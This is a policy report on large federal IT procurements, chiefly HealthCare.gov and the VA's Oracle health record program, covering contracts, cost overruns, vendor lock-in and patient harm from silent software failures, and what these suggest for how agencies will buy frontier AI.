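# What large federal IT failures predict about how the US government will adopt frontier AI

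## How federal agencies buy technology, and how often large programs fail

The United States government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology (IT). About 80 percent of that reportedly keeps existing systems running. The rest pays for new ones, including some very large programs that contractors build. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has said for decades that these investments too often fail, run late or cost more than planned, including in its *High-Risk Series* (2025).

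The same agencies now buy frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, from the few companies that make it. In the summer of 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, reached agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Defense Department signed agreements with four AI companies. Agencies make many of these purchases through the same offices and types of contract that handled the earlier programs. The record of those programs is therefore an obvious basis for a forecast, but the forecast's accuracy depends on why they failed.

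### One purchase from start to finish

HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, illustrates the process. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required the federal government to run an insurance marketplace for every state that did not set up its own. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), took on the job. CMS divided the work among 60 contracts with 33 companies, according to *Federal Marketplace Inadequacies in Contract Planning and Procurement*, a review by the department's independent inspector general. CGI Federal held the contract for the main software.

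GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) divides a federal purchase into three phases: before award, award and after award. Before award, an agency works out what it needs, studies the market and writes a solicitation, the document that invites companies to make offers. It also decides which rules will govern the contract. Most contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers contract types, commercial purchases and intellectual property rights, among other things.

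Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that awarding a new contract under the FAR can take two years. Agencies therefore often order from existing contracts. GSA manages the best-known set, the Federal Supply Schedules, which are catalogs of goods and services, from office furniture to medical equipment, that preapproved vendors sell at established prices. A schedule contract leaves quantities and dates open, and agencies place orders as needs arise. Open-ended contracts usually have a ceiling, the most that agencies may order under them. The Defense Department's four AI agreements of July 2025 had ceilings of $200 million each, which are spending limits rather than amounts spent.

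Those four deals were other transaction agreements, which are similar to contracts but generally not subject to the FAR. Congress has authorized certain agencies to use them for research, prototypes and follow-on production. They can attract companies that rarely sell to the government and do not want to set up special cost accounting for it. GAO has also found that they carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than FAR contracts.

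At the award stage, the agency evaluates the offers, negotiates the price and picks a winner. The contract type determines who pays if the work turns out harder than expected. Under a fixed-price contract, the company delivers for an agreed sum and pays any extra costs itself. This makes sense when the agency can define its requirements well enough for both sides to agree on a fair price. If it can't, the agency may use a cost-reimbursement contract and pay the company's allowable costs as they arise.

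CMS was still changing its requirements well into 2013, the year of the launch. It had given CGI Federal a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, under which the government reimburses costs and adds a set fee. CMS therefore carried the risk of cost growth and had to pay CGI Federal for hours spent correcting defects (HHS OIG, 2017). The estimated value of the contract rose from $58 million to $207 million, and that of the six key contracts together rose from $464 million to $824 million. Some of that growth came from requirements that CMS added after award, so not all of it was overrun.

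After award, the agency monitors the company's work and eventually closes out the contract. Before a system goes live, a senior official must also sign an authorization to operate, which declares that the agency accepts the remaining security risk. The authorization is poor evidence that the risk is small. At CMS, it normally lasts one to three years and comes with documentation of security testing. On September 24, 2013, a week before HealthCare.gov opened, the agency's chief information security officer raised concerns about the lack of security testing on the main software. Three days later, the head of CMS signed a six-month interim authorization on the condition that CMS complete the testing after launch. Further testing took place in December, and the system received a full one-year authorization in March 2014.

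### What makes a vendor hard to leave

In the winter of 2013–14, CMS replaced CGI Federal with Accenture. The handover is a useful case for studying vendor lock-in, a buyer's dependence on one supplier because switching would take too long, cost too much or lose too much data. This dependence has five parts, and one of them can be enough to keep an agency from switching.

Data is one reason agencies can find it hard to switch vendors. An agency's records may be in a format that only the vendor can read, or the agency may lack the legal right to share technical data with a competitor. The Defense Department has reported higher maintenance costs and lower readiness for weapons systems when it did not obtain the necessary data rights.

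Custom work also makes a product harder to replace, because the interfaces and special features an agency has built around it lose much of their value without it. As late as August 2013, CMS staff asked whether to scrap the software and start over. After the launch, CMS and its advisers chose to fix the existing code, largely because starting over would have taken so long.

The people who understand a system's code often work for the vendor, so a replacement contractor may have to learn the system from them. Accenture's staff had to spend January 2014 shadowing CGI Federal's. CGI Federal kept the lead through February and supported Accenture in March. Accenture took over fully only after enrollment closed, and CGI Federal was still available for advice.

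Contract terms can make such a handover easier or harder. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind most agencies, told agencies to address vendor lock-in in their AI contracts. It also told them to ask bidders for knowledge transfer, portable data and models, clear licensing and transparent prices.

The last part is that the agency had no tested alternative. Before the launch, CMS planned to handle an outage by having people fill out paper applications with help from a call center. Afterwards it paid separate groups of developers to build replacements for three main components: account creation, the application form and the tool for comparing plans.

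CMS replaced CGI Federal with Accenture within a few months, but conditions were unusually favorable. Accenture had worked on several state marketplaces and had built one of the federal system's connections to the tax authorities. CGI Federal cooperated, even though its managers said they had learned of the switch from the *Washington Post*. To move that quickly, CMS awarded the new contract without full and open competition, which probably weakened its bargaining position with Accenture.

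### How many projects run far over budget

Federal IT management has been on GAO's high-risk list of government activities especially vulnerable to waste and mismanagement since 2015. GAO has made 1,881 recommendations on federal IT since 2010, and as of January 2025 agencies had not carried out 463 of them, about a quarter. Of the 69 that GAO ranks as priorities, 32 remained open. The causes GAO names most often are weak project planning, poorly defined requirements and ineffective oversight by executives, especially chief information officers. In December 2014 Congress passed a law to strengthen those officers' authority and require annual reviews of each agency's IT portfolio. GAO's *IT Portfolio Management* (2024) reported that agencies had not completed the reviews.

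None of these numbers is a failure rate. A count of open recommendations measures how slowly agencies act on advice, and one troubled program can account for many of them. VA's health record program alone had 13 in July 2025, according to congressional testimony by GAO's director for IT and cybersecurity (Harris 2025, *Veterans Affairs*).

Better evidence on frequency comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, Alexander Budzier and colleagues at Oxford University, who compare what projects cost with what their sponsors expected. Their largest such study, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2022), covers 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. Of these, 2,653 belonged to 104 US government agencies, whose records the researchers obtained through freedom of information requests. Among the 4,677 projects with both an estimated and an actual cost, the actual cost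 averaged 1.8 times the estimate, but the median ratio was 1.0. Public-sector projects had a higher mean, 2.1, and the same median.

The exact counts appeared a year later, when Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023), in *Author's clarification*, added them in a footnote:

| Actual cost compared with the estimate | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the estimate | 2,807 | 60% |
| Above the estimate, up to double | 1,375 | 29% |
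| More than double | 495 | 11% |

A small example shows how the mean ratio of cost to budget can be 1.8 when the median is 1.0. Suppose an agency has ten projects, each with a budget of $10 million. Nine finish on budget and the tenth costs $90 million. The mean ratio is 1.8, although no project has a ratio close to that. A manager who used the mean to set aside $18 million for each project would have $8 million too much for nine of them and $72 million too little for the tenth.

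Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law, a curve with a long, slowly thinning tail, to the 495 projects that cost more than double their estimate. On their fit, the chance that such a project's ratio of actual to estimated cost exceeds *x* is (*x*/2)^−1.3. About one in eight of these projects would therefore cost more than ten times the estimate, and their average ratio would be roughly 8.7. The other 4,182 projects must then have averaged about 1.0. By this estimate, about a tenth of all the projects produced nearly all of the average overrun.

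The 8.7 figure is uncertain because the average of such a long tail is sensitive to small changes in the fitted exponent. In the more extreme parts of the tail, the fit has no finite mean, so the average tends to rise as the sample grows. So 1.8 can't serve as a forecast for a new program. A more useful reading is that most projects finish near budget, about one in ten costs more than double its budget, and nobody can predict how bad the worst will be.

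Earlier work by the same group found a similar pattern. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) examined 1,355 much larger public-sector projects, averaging around $130 million. The typical project met its budget and took 24 percent longer than planned, but 18 percent of projects overran by more than a quarter, with a median overrun of 130 percent among those. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier) classed one in six projects as extreme cases, with an average overrun of 200 percent. The three studies' samples may well overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were separate.

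In the 2012 study, about a quarter of standard software projects ran far over budget, compared with 18 percent of projects with custom software. Buying a commercial product may therefore not protect an agency from overruns. Each additional year of duration also raised a project's average cost risk by 4.2 percentage points.

These data have gaps, and most of them make the record look better than it is. The 2022 study leaves out canceled projects. Only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to take part, and firms with good results may be more willing to share them. Most of the projects were also small, with a median estimate of $0.7 million, although the tail was similar for larger ones. For questions of safety, the biggest gap is that the ratio covers only cost, so a system that comes in on budget and then loses a patient's test order counts as a success.

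### A failed launch and its repair

HealthCare.gov opened on October 1, 2013. About 250,000 people were on the site at once, five times as many as CMS had expected, and outages began within two hours. Six people applied and chose an insurance plan that day.

Heavy traffic was only part of the problem. The first bottleneck was the component that created accounts and checked identities. QSSI, which built it, told investigators it had not known that every visitor would have to use the component. It had expected a separate tool to let people browse plans without an account, but CMS postponed that tool a few weeks before launch. CMS officials later said the tool would have required an account anyway. CMS and QSSI had evidently never agreed on how the two components would work together.

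An end-to-end test would very likely have exposed this, but CMS never completed one because the pieces arrived too late. Its leaders never formally discussed a delay. The law required only that coverage begin by January 1, 2014, but some staff believed it also fixed the October date.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that chain reactions between connected parts also explain the most extreme cost overruns. They simulated a system of 300 components in which a problem in one spreads to every component that depends on it, and 5,000 runs produced a long tail much like the one in their data. This makes the mechanism plausible but does not confirm it, because they did not test it on real projects and had built two very highly connected components into the model.

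Repairing HealthCare.gov took about two months. HHS put a new manager in charge on October 22, and engineers from technology firms joined the staff of CMS and its contractors. CMS hired QSSI to coordinate all the companies, which CMS had previously tried to do itself. CMS also bought tools to monitor the site. One engineer recalled that before then, the team often learned of outages from CNN. The site worked 42 percent of the time in early November and more than 90 percent by the end of the month. When the first enrollment period closed in the spring, 5.4 million people had selected a plan.

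Less visible faults lasted longer. In February 2014 the system still could not resolve about 2.6 million of 2.9 million mismatches between what applicants had entered and what federal records showed. HHS OIG also found that some controls meant to ensure correct eligibility decisions did not work. The outage was obvious, and the White House, Congress and the press were watching. A wrong decision about one applicant is harder to notice, so the speed of the outage repair is a poor guide to how soon an agency will find such errors.

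### Causes in the buyer and causes in the product

Auditors generally study programs that are in trouble or cost a great deal. Investigators interviewed 86 people and read thousands of documents about HealthCare.gov because its launch had failed. In choosing reports for its high-risk update, GAO favored those with open priority recommendations or strong interest from Congress, among other criteria. GAO's *Mission-Critical Information Technology* (2025) covers the 16 acquisitions that matter most to agencies' missions, with an expected total cost of at least $50 billion. GAO also hand-picked the 13 AI purchases it examined in 2026, and it does not generalize from them. Studies like these can show in detail how a program went wrong, but not how many other programs had equally poor planning and turned out fine, so they are much better evidence of why programs fail than of how often.

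GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covers all 24 of the Defense Department's major IT business programs, including those without reported problems. Since January 2023, 12 had reported cost increases (median $173.5 million), seven had reported delays (median 15 months), and 10 had reported neither. The program offices supplied this information themselves, and the window of about two years leaves out earlier problems, so the true record is probably somewhat worse.

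Such counts may become harder to make because the list of programs came from OMB's public IT Dashboard, which OMB moved to retire in early 2026. In August, GAO was still asking what agencies would have to report in its place.

Auditors' evidence on causes tilts toward faults that an agency can fix, because GAO and the inspectors general address their recommendations to agencies. HHS OIG called the lack of clear leadership the most critical failing in the HealthCare.gov case. Several CMS officials who arrived after the launch disagreed, at least in part, because they thought the difficulty of the project had done as much damage as poor management.

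The cost data give those officials some support. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the tails for US federal projects and for private firms' projects, which weakens the case that extreme overruns are peculiar to government. But the test could have missed a real difference, and the public-sector mean was well above the private one, 2.1 against 1.4. VA's history also suggests that the buyer contributes to failure. Harris recounted that VA failed three times between 2001 and 2018 to replace its health record system, and in 2023 halted the rollout of its fourth attempt.

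This disagreement matters a great deal for AI. An agency that writes vague requirements, provides little oversight and lacks technical staff will bring those problems to its next purchase, whatever it buys. Other causes of failure, such as long builds and hundreds of interlocking parts, come from the product. A frontier model rented by the month may have fewer of these problems, but it may also have faults that no health record system had. Applying the lessons of large IT failures to AI therefore requires separating, for each failure, the causes that came from the agency from those that came from the product.

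## The VA health record contract: cost, schedule and dependence on one vendor

VA clinicians use a health record system to document care for more than 9 million veterans and to order drugs, tests and referrals. Since 2018 the department has been replacing its own system with a commercial product that Oracle now sells. The contract began with a ceiling of about $10 billion. VA raised the ceiling to about $27 billion in August 2026, when roughly nine in ten of its 170 medical centers still used the old software. The way VA bought the system and the kind of product it chose both help explain the increase.

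### Three failed attempts and a purchase without competition

For more than 30 years, VA's hospitals have run on VistA, the Veterans Health Information Systems and Technology Architecture. VistA is expensive to maintain and poorly suited to exchanging records with the Defense Department or with the private clinicians who treat veterans at VA's expense. Starting in 2001, VA tried three times to modernize it, through HealtheVet, the integrated Electronic Health Record and VistA Evolution. Harris (2026), in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, told a House committee that VA abandoned all three because of poor planning, high costs and missing capabilities.

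In June 2017 VA's secretary announced that the department would change its plans and buy the commercial system that the Defense Department was already installing, configured for veterans' care. With all the data in one system, the two departments would no longer have to exchange and reconcile records.

Because VA wanted to share a system with the Defense Department, it chose that department's vendor, Cerner, and awarded it the contract without competition in May 2018. After three failures, buying a working product was reasonable, and a shared record would be a real benefit. But VA had no rival bids to compare with Cerner's price and schedule, and no runner-up to turn to if Cerner performed badly.

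VA planned to move its medical centers to the new system over about a decade. The first, in Spokane, Washington, switched in October 2020. VA paused after a review in 2021, then converted four more between March and June 2022: Walla Walla in Washington, Columbus in Ohio, and Roseburg and White City in Oregon. Oracle bought Cerner in June 2022, four years into the contract, which left VA dependent on a company it had not chosen.

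### The pause and the new terms of 2023

Users at the first sites reported problems with patient safety and reliability, and in April 2023 VA halted the rollout so it could improve the system at the sites already using it. The one exception was a hospital in North Chicago that VA runs with the Defense Department. It switched to the new system in March 2024.

The first five years of the contract ended in May 2023, a month after the halt. VA and Oracle replaced the next five-year term with five one-year terms and agreed on larger penalties for poor performance. VA's inspector general found weak controls for handling outages and other major incidents, and attributed them mainly to the wording of the original 2018 contract, according to Briefly's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge*.

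Penalties give a vendor a reason to keep the existing sites running well. The annual terms were supposed to go further by giving VA a regular chance to leave or demand a better deal. The value of that chance depends on the buyer's alternatives. VA spent the pause improving Oracle's software at the first five sites, which made staying more attractive but did not create an alternative.

In December 2024 VA announced that it would resume deployment at four Michigan medical centers, and in March 2025 it added nine more medical centers to the plan for 2026. The Michigan sites went live in April 2026, three years after the halt.

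### What the cost figures measure

Figures for this program in press reports and congressional hearings range from $10 billion to $56.5 billion, and they measure different things. The contract ceiling covers only what VA orders from Oracle. Obligations are what VA has legally committed to spend on Oracle and everything else in the program. Life cycle cost is an estimate for the whole program, including years of operation after the last site switches to the new system.

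| Date | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | About $10 billion | Ceiling of the contract with Cerner, now Oracle |
| 2019 | About $16 billion | VA's estimate of the program's cost |
| 2022 | $49.8 billion | Independent estimate of life cycle cost: a 13-year rollout ($32.7 billion), then 15 years of operation ($17.1 billion) |
| March 2025 | $13.84 billion | Obligations since October 2017 |
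| September 2025 | $37.2 billion | VA's estimate for the rollout through 2031 |
| August 2026 | About $27 billion | New ceiling of the Oracle contract |
| September 2026 | About $48 billion | VA's estimate: about $37 billion for the rollout and $11 billion for operation |
| November 2026 | $56.5 billion | VA's latest estimate, which auditors cannot yet verify |

A contract ceiling reveals little about the total cost of a program. According to Harris, VA had obligated $13.84 billion by March 2025, of which $5.85 billion, or 42 percent, was for the Oracle contract. Another $3.35 billion went to IT infrastructure and $2.85 billion to the Veterans Health Administration, the part of VA that runs the hospitals. The rest went to program management and VA's central IT office.

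The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, produced the 2022 estimate. Healthcare Dive reported that Harris thought it was probably more realistic than VA's $16 billion estimate, although neither included the effect of the long pause.

VA's September 2026 total of $48 billion is slightly below the institute's $49.8 billion, but the estimate for implementation rose. The Spokesman-Review compared the two implementation figures, and VA's $37.2 billion is 14 percent higher than the institute's. The total fell only because VA allowed about $11 billion for operation, compared with the institute's $17.1 billion. VA may have counted fewer years. When a member of Congress asked whether the $48 billion was an independent estimate, Deputy Secretary Paul Lawrence conceded that it was not.

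Two months later, *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the $56.5 billion figure and noted that federal auditors were still waiting for the records behind it. Without those records, outsiders cannot tell how much of the extra $8.5 billion comes from higher costs and how much from a broader definition of the program.

The exchange with Lawrence appears in *VA Said Electronic Health Record Modernization Would Cost $10 Billion*, published by MOAA, an association of military officers. The rest of the headline puts the cost at $48 billion now, but the first figure is the ceiling on one contract and the second is the estimated cost of the entire program. On a fairer comparison, the contract's ceiling is 2.7 times its original level, and VA's own estimate of the program's total cost has roughly tripled since 2019, though part of that growth may come from counting more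 years of operation. If these estimates hold, the program will cost more than double its original estimate, as roughly one in ten projects did in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data.

### Why the ceiling rose, and who should pay

*Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract* (Will, 2026) quotes contracting documents in which VA attributed the increase to "unanticipated complexities" and "extensive site-specific customizations," among other factors. VA also wrote that it expected to reach the old ceiling by the end of December 2026. Orders had evidently accelerated. VA had obligated $5.85 billion in nearly seven years and now expected to use the remaining $4 billion or so in 21 months, almost three times the earlier monthly rate.

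The original $10 billion ceiling was meant to cover the whole ten-year rollout but lasted for only about 19 sites. That is more than $500 million per site, while the additional $17 billion comes to roughly $113 million for each of the remaining 151. These averages are only rough unit costs, because the early money also paid for design work that VA need not repeat, and some of the new money will pay for operating the system. Even so, the new ceiling looks sufficient only if later sites cost far less than the first ones. That depends heavily on avoiding the site-specific customization that VA blamed for exhausting the old ceiling.

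VA officials have some reason to expect this. VA Secretary Doug Collins said that about 90 percent of the product is now the same at every medical center, and he credited this standardization with helping the 2026 rollouts. The VA has yet to show that it can maintain this standardization at the larger, more complicated hospitals still to come.

Members of Congress were angry partly because Oracle had seemed to promise, when it took over Cerner in 2022, that taxpayers would not bear an overrun. At a hearing in November 2026, House committee chairman Mike Bost quoted Mike Sicilia, now one of Oracle's chief executives, as saying in 2022 that the company was prepared to bear significant cost overruns and "remain within the existing budget envelope," according to J News Network's *Oracle CEO testifies under subpoena over VA health-record contract’s $27 billion ceiling* (2026). Will described a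 narrower commitment, under which Oracle would absorb costs above the original ceiling if they resulted from "performance or workflow" problems.

Sicilia argued that the work had grown and therefore required a larger budget, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Lawmakers press Oracle CEO on ballooning VA EHR modernization costs*. The dispute is therefore about how to classify each change. Suppose nurses at one hospital cannot complete a routine order in the new software, and Oracle alters the screens for them. If the original product should have handled the order, the alteration corrects a workflow problem and Oracle's promise covers it. If VA asked for something new, the alteration expands the scope and VA pays. Customization for individual sites could include much of both. A promise to a Senate committee is also weaker than a contract term that defines these categories and specifies who pays for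 each.

The way Congress learned of the increase made the dispute worse. *House panel subpoenas Oracle heads over VA health record overhaul’s ballooning costs* (Graham, 2026) reported that the House Veterans' Affairs Committee voted 19–0 on September 2 to subpoena Sicilia and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison. *Here’s how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify* (Will, 2026) reported that a VA spokesman responded to complaints of secrecy by pointing out that the department had given members of Congress its $37.2 billion estimate a year earlier. It also reported the reply from a spokesperson for the committee's Democrats, who said VA had never shown its calculations or disclosed that Oracle's part would be nearly $27 billion. The two accounts are compatible, because VA could have shared the total without disclosing Oracle's part.

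In December 2025, Harris told lawmakers that GAO had not received VA's cost estimate, and the program's acting director promised to provide it, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Question VA’s EHRM Program Cost Estimate as April Restart Nears*. Nine months later, GAO told the House committee that it still lacked an updated estimate.

In November, Sicilia also answered questions about the negotiations, testifying that Oracle's leaders had not influenced them (Oliverio, 2026, *Oracle leaders did not influence negotiations on overrun VA contract, CEO testifies*). Ellison is due to testify on December 10.

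### How each converted site makes leaving harder

To convert a hospital to the new system, VA installs the software and may also have to upgrade the building's wiring, cooling and data cabling and make room for new equipment. It copies patients' records out of VistA, and the staff learn new ways of doing routine tasks. From the first day of use, clinicians create records that exist only in the new system.

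To leave Oracle, VA would have to repeat much of this at every converted site, whether it went back to VistA or moved to a third product. It would also have to move the newer records, which is risky too. GAO found in 2022 that clinicians had difficulties with the quality of the data VA had moved into Oracle's system. Leaving at the time of the 2023 halt would have meant converting five sites again. By November 2026 it would have meant 19, and it will mean 45 by the end of 2027 if VA keeps to its plan.

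VA also has to keep VistA running until the last hospital has switched. Until then, it pays for two systems and needs staff who understand each of them. VA can't save money by shutting VistA down until the rollout ends, so halting partway through means paying for both systems for longer. This gives VA's leaders a strong reason to keep going, even when problems at the converted sites would justify a pause.

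VistA is also the only alternative to Oracle that VA has tested in its own hospitals, and it still serves about 150 of them. But fewer people use it daily after each conversion, and VA has little reason to improve a system it intends to retire in 2031 or to train new specialists in it. VistA is therefore likely to become a worse fallback while the cost of leaving Oracle rises.

VA's current contract with Oracle expires in May 2028. VA acknowledged to GAO that some medical centers would not have the new system by then, and that the cost of installing it there would depend on a future purchase. VA could in principle open that purchase to competition, but a new vendor would have to either replace Oracle's software at dozens of hospitals or install a different product at the rest. The second option would give VA a third system to run and undermine the plan for a single record shared with the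 military. VA has instead sought to extend Oracle's contract through 2031.

VA's bargaining position was probably strongest in 2023, when only five sites depended on the software and the rollout had stopped. It obtained annual terms and larger penalties. In the summer of 2026, VA was months from exhausting the contract ceiling and only partway through the year's 13 conversions, and the program would have stopped if VA and Oracle had failed to agree. VA's requirements may really have cost $17 billion more, so this does not prove that Oracle exploited its position, but VA had little way to find out what another company would charge.

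Collins overstated the situation in November when he said, "I don't have an option. This is what we use now." Almost nine in ten medical centers were still using something else. Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Republican on the House committee, had told Lawrence that he would prefer to end the contract. VA cannot recover the billions already spent whether it stays or leaves, so they are not a reason to stay. The better reasons are that VistA is old, the Defense Department has finished moving to Oracle's software, and a fifth attempt could take another decade.

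CMS could change contractors on HealthCare.gov by handing the site's code to Accenture. VA cannot do the same with its health record software, because Oracle owns it and sells it to many other customers, so replacing Oracle would mean replacing the system. VA weakened its position by forgoing competition in 2018, but even a well-run competition would have left it dependent on the winner to some degree once the conversions began.

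### The 2026 rollouts and what GAO has verified

VA converted all 13 medical centers scheduled for 2026 to its new electronic health record, finishing with Cleveland and Anchorage in October. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testimony to a Senate committee on November 18, called the pace considerably faster than before, with 13 sites converted in six months compared with six between October 2020 and March 2024. By VA's count, the new sites brought the system to more than 780,000 veterans and 42,000 VA clinicians and staff.

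Lawrence described the year as the groundwork for 26 more conversions in 2027. Collins said that the last two sites, Cleveland and Anchorage, "had no problems at all," but they had been using the system for only a few weeks at that point. The four Michigan sites had used it longer, and VA officials told GAO that they were generally meeting their performance targets. The officials took this to mean that the hospitals could generally serve veterans as well as they had before the switch. That would be a clear improvement on the early sites, but a modest result for a new system.

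GAO repeated this account without endorsing it. According to EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026), GAO had not assessed whether VA's measures were valid or its data reliable, and VA had not finished surveying user satisfaction. The speed of the rollout is therefore well established, but the evidence for its quality comes mostly from VA's own assessment.

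In 2021, GAO urged VA to postpone further conversions until it had dealt with all critical and high-severity problems found in testing. By August 2026, GAO had verified that VA was converting sites only when no such problems remained, and had closed both recommendations. But these tests can't show how the system performs in daily use, and as of August VA still had no plans for the independent operational assessment that GAO recommended in 2023.

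Those two recommendations were among 18 that GAO made in five reports between 2020 and 2025. In December 2025, VA had still not fully carried out 16 of them, according to *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2025). The number fell to 14 in August 2026 and to 11 in November, so VA made more progress in that year than in the several years before it.

But the count treats every recommendation alike, and some are much easier to satisfy than others. GAO had asked VA to set a target for each of nine performance measures. One was the time taken to resolve users' requests for changes. VA found that its stable baseline was 80 days or less and made that its target. GAO closed the recommendation because VA now had a target, but VA could meet that target without getting any faster.

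In March 2025, GAO made two of its harder recommendations, asking for an independent life cycle cost estimate and a reliable master schedule. A master schedule lists all the work in a program and links each task to those that depend on it, so managers can see how a delay in one task would affect others. In November 2026, GAO found that VA's schedule still did not cover all the required work and lacked detailed documentation for the activities it listed.

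VA plans to convert all 170 medical centers to Oracle's system by November 2031. If it converts 26 in 2027, 125 will remain, and it will have to convert about 32 a year for almost four years, nearly two and a half times the number it converted in 2026. Teams will have to prepare new hospitals while others are still helping the previous group adjust. A site that needs more help than planned could delay several others, and VA would have to pay for both Oracle's system and VistA for each additional year. The first four conversions of 2027, in Wisconsin and Michigan, are due in January.

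## Patient harm in the VA system: lost orders, outages and incomplete testing

VA's new health record system delayed or blocked care for some patients at the first hospitals to use it. The department's inspector general (VA OIG) traced several of these failures to specific causes in the software, testing and contract. The hardest to catch were silent failures, in which the system does not do what the user asked but gives no sign of it. People notice a crash at once and can switch to paper, but after a silent failure they carry on as if the task were done, and the harm can grow until somebody notices.

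### How an order could disappear

In October 2020, clinicians in Spokane began using the new system to order scans, tests and follow-up appointments. Some of those orders never arrived. According to VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022), it happened like this:

1. A clinician entered an order and picked a location from a drop-down list, such as the clinic that should see the patient.
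2. The list showed every location at the facility, but the software could deliver each type of order only to locations that Cerner, the vendor at the time, had linked to it.
3. If the clinician picked a location without that link, the system still accepted the signature and showed that the order had gone through.
4. The system then put the order in a holding list called the unknown queue. The clinic never received the order, and hospital staff could not see the queue.

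VistA, the old system, handles the same mistake differently. It alerts the clinician and does not accept the signature until the order is valid.

Four days after the launch, a radiology technician reported missing orders because patients had been asking about scans that nobody had scheduled. The next day, Cerner's support staff found more than 2,000 lost orders. VA knew within a week that orders were being lost, but fixing the problem took far longer. A Cerner employee had to send the hospital a daily list of lost orders, and hospital staff canceled and reentered each one by hand. Cerner removed the unlinked locations from the menu in September 2021 and added a warning for clinicians in February 2022, 16 months after the launch. VA could not generate the list itself until March 2022.

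Between October 2020 and June 2021, the system failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, including 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services. VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 cases and found that 149 patients had been harmed: two had major harm, 52 moderate and 95 minor. VA's definition of minor harm excludes any injury, longer hospital stay or higher level of care, so most of the 149 cases were delays without a lasting effect.

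In one of the two major cases, a psychiatrist saw a homeless veteran who had recently screened positive for suicide risk, and ordered a follow-up visit in four weeks. The order went to the unknown queue and nobody scheduled the visit. Six weeks after the first appointment, the veteran called a crisis line with a plan for suicide and spent time in a psychiatric hospital. In a case that VA classed as minor, a patient with uncontrolled diabetes went 14 months without an appointment about treatment.

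VA usually scores a safety risk by its severity and frequency. For the new software, it added a third score for how easily staff could detect the problem. Reviewers rated the unknown queue as major in severity, frequent and very difficult to detect.

### The dispute over the queue

Cerner's customers had discussed problems with the queue on a company user forum as early as 2014. VA OIG found no evidence that the company gave VA usable information about the queue before the launch. Cerner's records stated that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that leader and the leader's supervisor told investigators they had not known about it. VA could not produce the email that supposedly recorded the approval.

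VA's deputy secretary accepted the inspector general's recommendations but disputed much of the report. He attributed most unfilled orders to human error, such as data entry mistakes. This is a weak defense, because clinicians make mistakes in any system and VistA would have caught this kind.

His objection to the count is stronger. He argued that it should exclude the radiology orders because they were not truly unfilled. Radiology staff with the right access could find them in another part of the system. VA OIG kept them in the total because staff still had to deal with each one, but 2,512 is a better figure than 11,000 for the number of orders that were hardest to find.

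The deputy secretary also wanted a comparison with unfilled orders in VistA, the old system. Without that comparison, the 149 cases show that the new system harmed patients, but not whether patients were safer overall under VistA.

VA's leaders were slow to acknowledge the harm. In April 2022 the program's executive director told Congress there was no evidence the system had harmed any patients. VA staff had sent the director's office details of patient harm four months earlier. In June the director told the inspector general's staff that work on the queue was complete and that it held 28 orders on average. The inspector general's staff had checked that morning and found 522 orders in it, across six medical centers.

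### Wrong medication data at hospitals still using VistA

Veterans can get care at any VA hospital, so the old system, VistA, and the new one have to exchange records. When a clinician at a VistA hospital prescribes a drug, VistA checks it against the patient's allergies and other drugs, including those recorded in the new system. VistA identifies each drug by a code number.

A software error in the new system attached the wrong codes to some prescriptions filled by VA's mail-order pharmacy. Patients still received the right drugs, and the new system's records were correct. But VistA checked new prescriptions against drugs the patients were not taking, according to VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024).

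The error began in October 2020, but VA did not discover it until March 31, 2023, when VistA warned a clinician about an interaction between two drugs that do not interact and hospital staff looked into it. When the fault instead suppressed a genuine warning, the clinician would have seen nothing unusual.

Oracle fixed the code within a week, but the fix did not correct the records the system had already sent. In December 2023, data on about 120,000 patients were still wrong, and about 67,000 of them had received prescriptions at VistA hospitals. VA had withdrawn its request for corrected data because the affected prescriptions would all expire by April 2024.

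While looking for the cause, VA found other errors in the exchange. Some discontinued drugs appeared as active, some prescriptions were missing, and some allergy warnings did not appear. VA could not tell which patients these errors affected, so it classed as at risk all of the roughly 250,000 people with a prescription or allergy recorded at a new site. It did not know how many of them were harmed. VA OIG described one patient with adrenal insufficiency, a hormone deficiency, who did not get a lifesaving drug on admission to a VistA hospital. Inaccurate medication data had influenced the patient's care.

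The tests had missed these problems because they checked that the new system sent the data, but not that the data were accurate when VistA used them. Oracle tested the connection under a plan that VA's own program office had written. Looking up a few test prescriptions in VistA would have been an obvious addition, but it might still have missed the wrong drug codes. That error occurred only when the mail-order pharmacy processed a prescription together with at least one other, so the testers would have had to include that combination.

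VA OIG closed the last of its nine recommendations on these problems in August 2025, after VA had corrected the data and notified patients.

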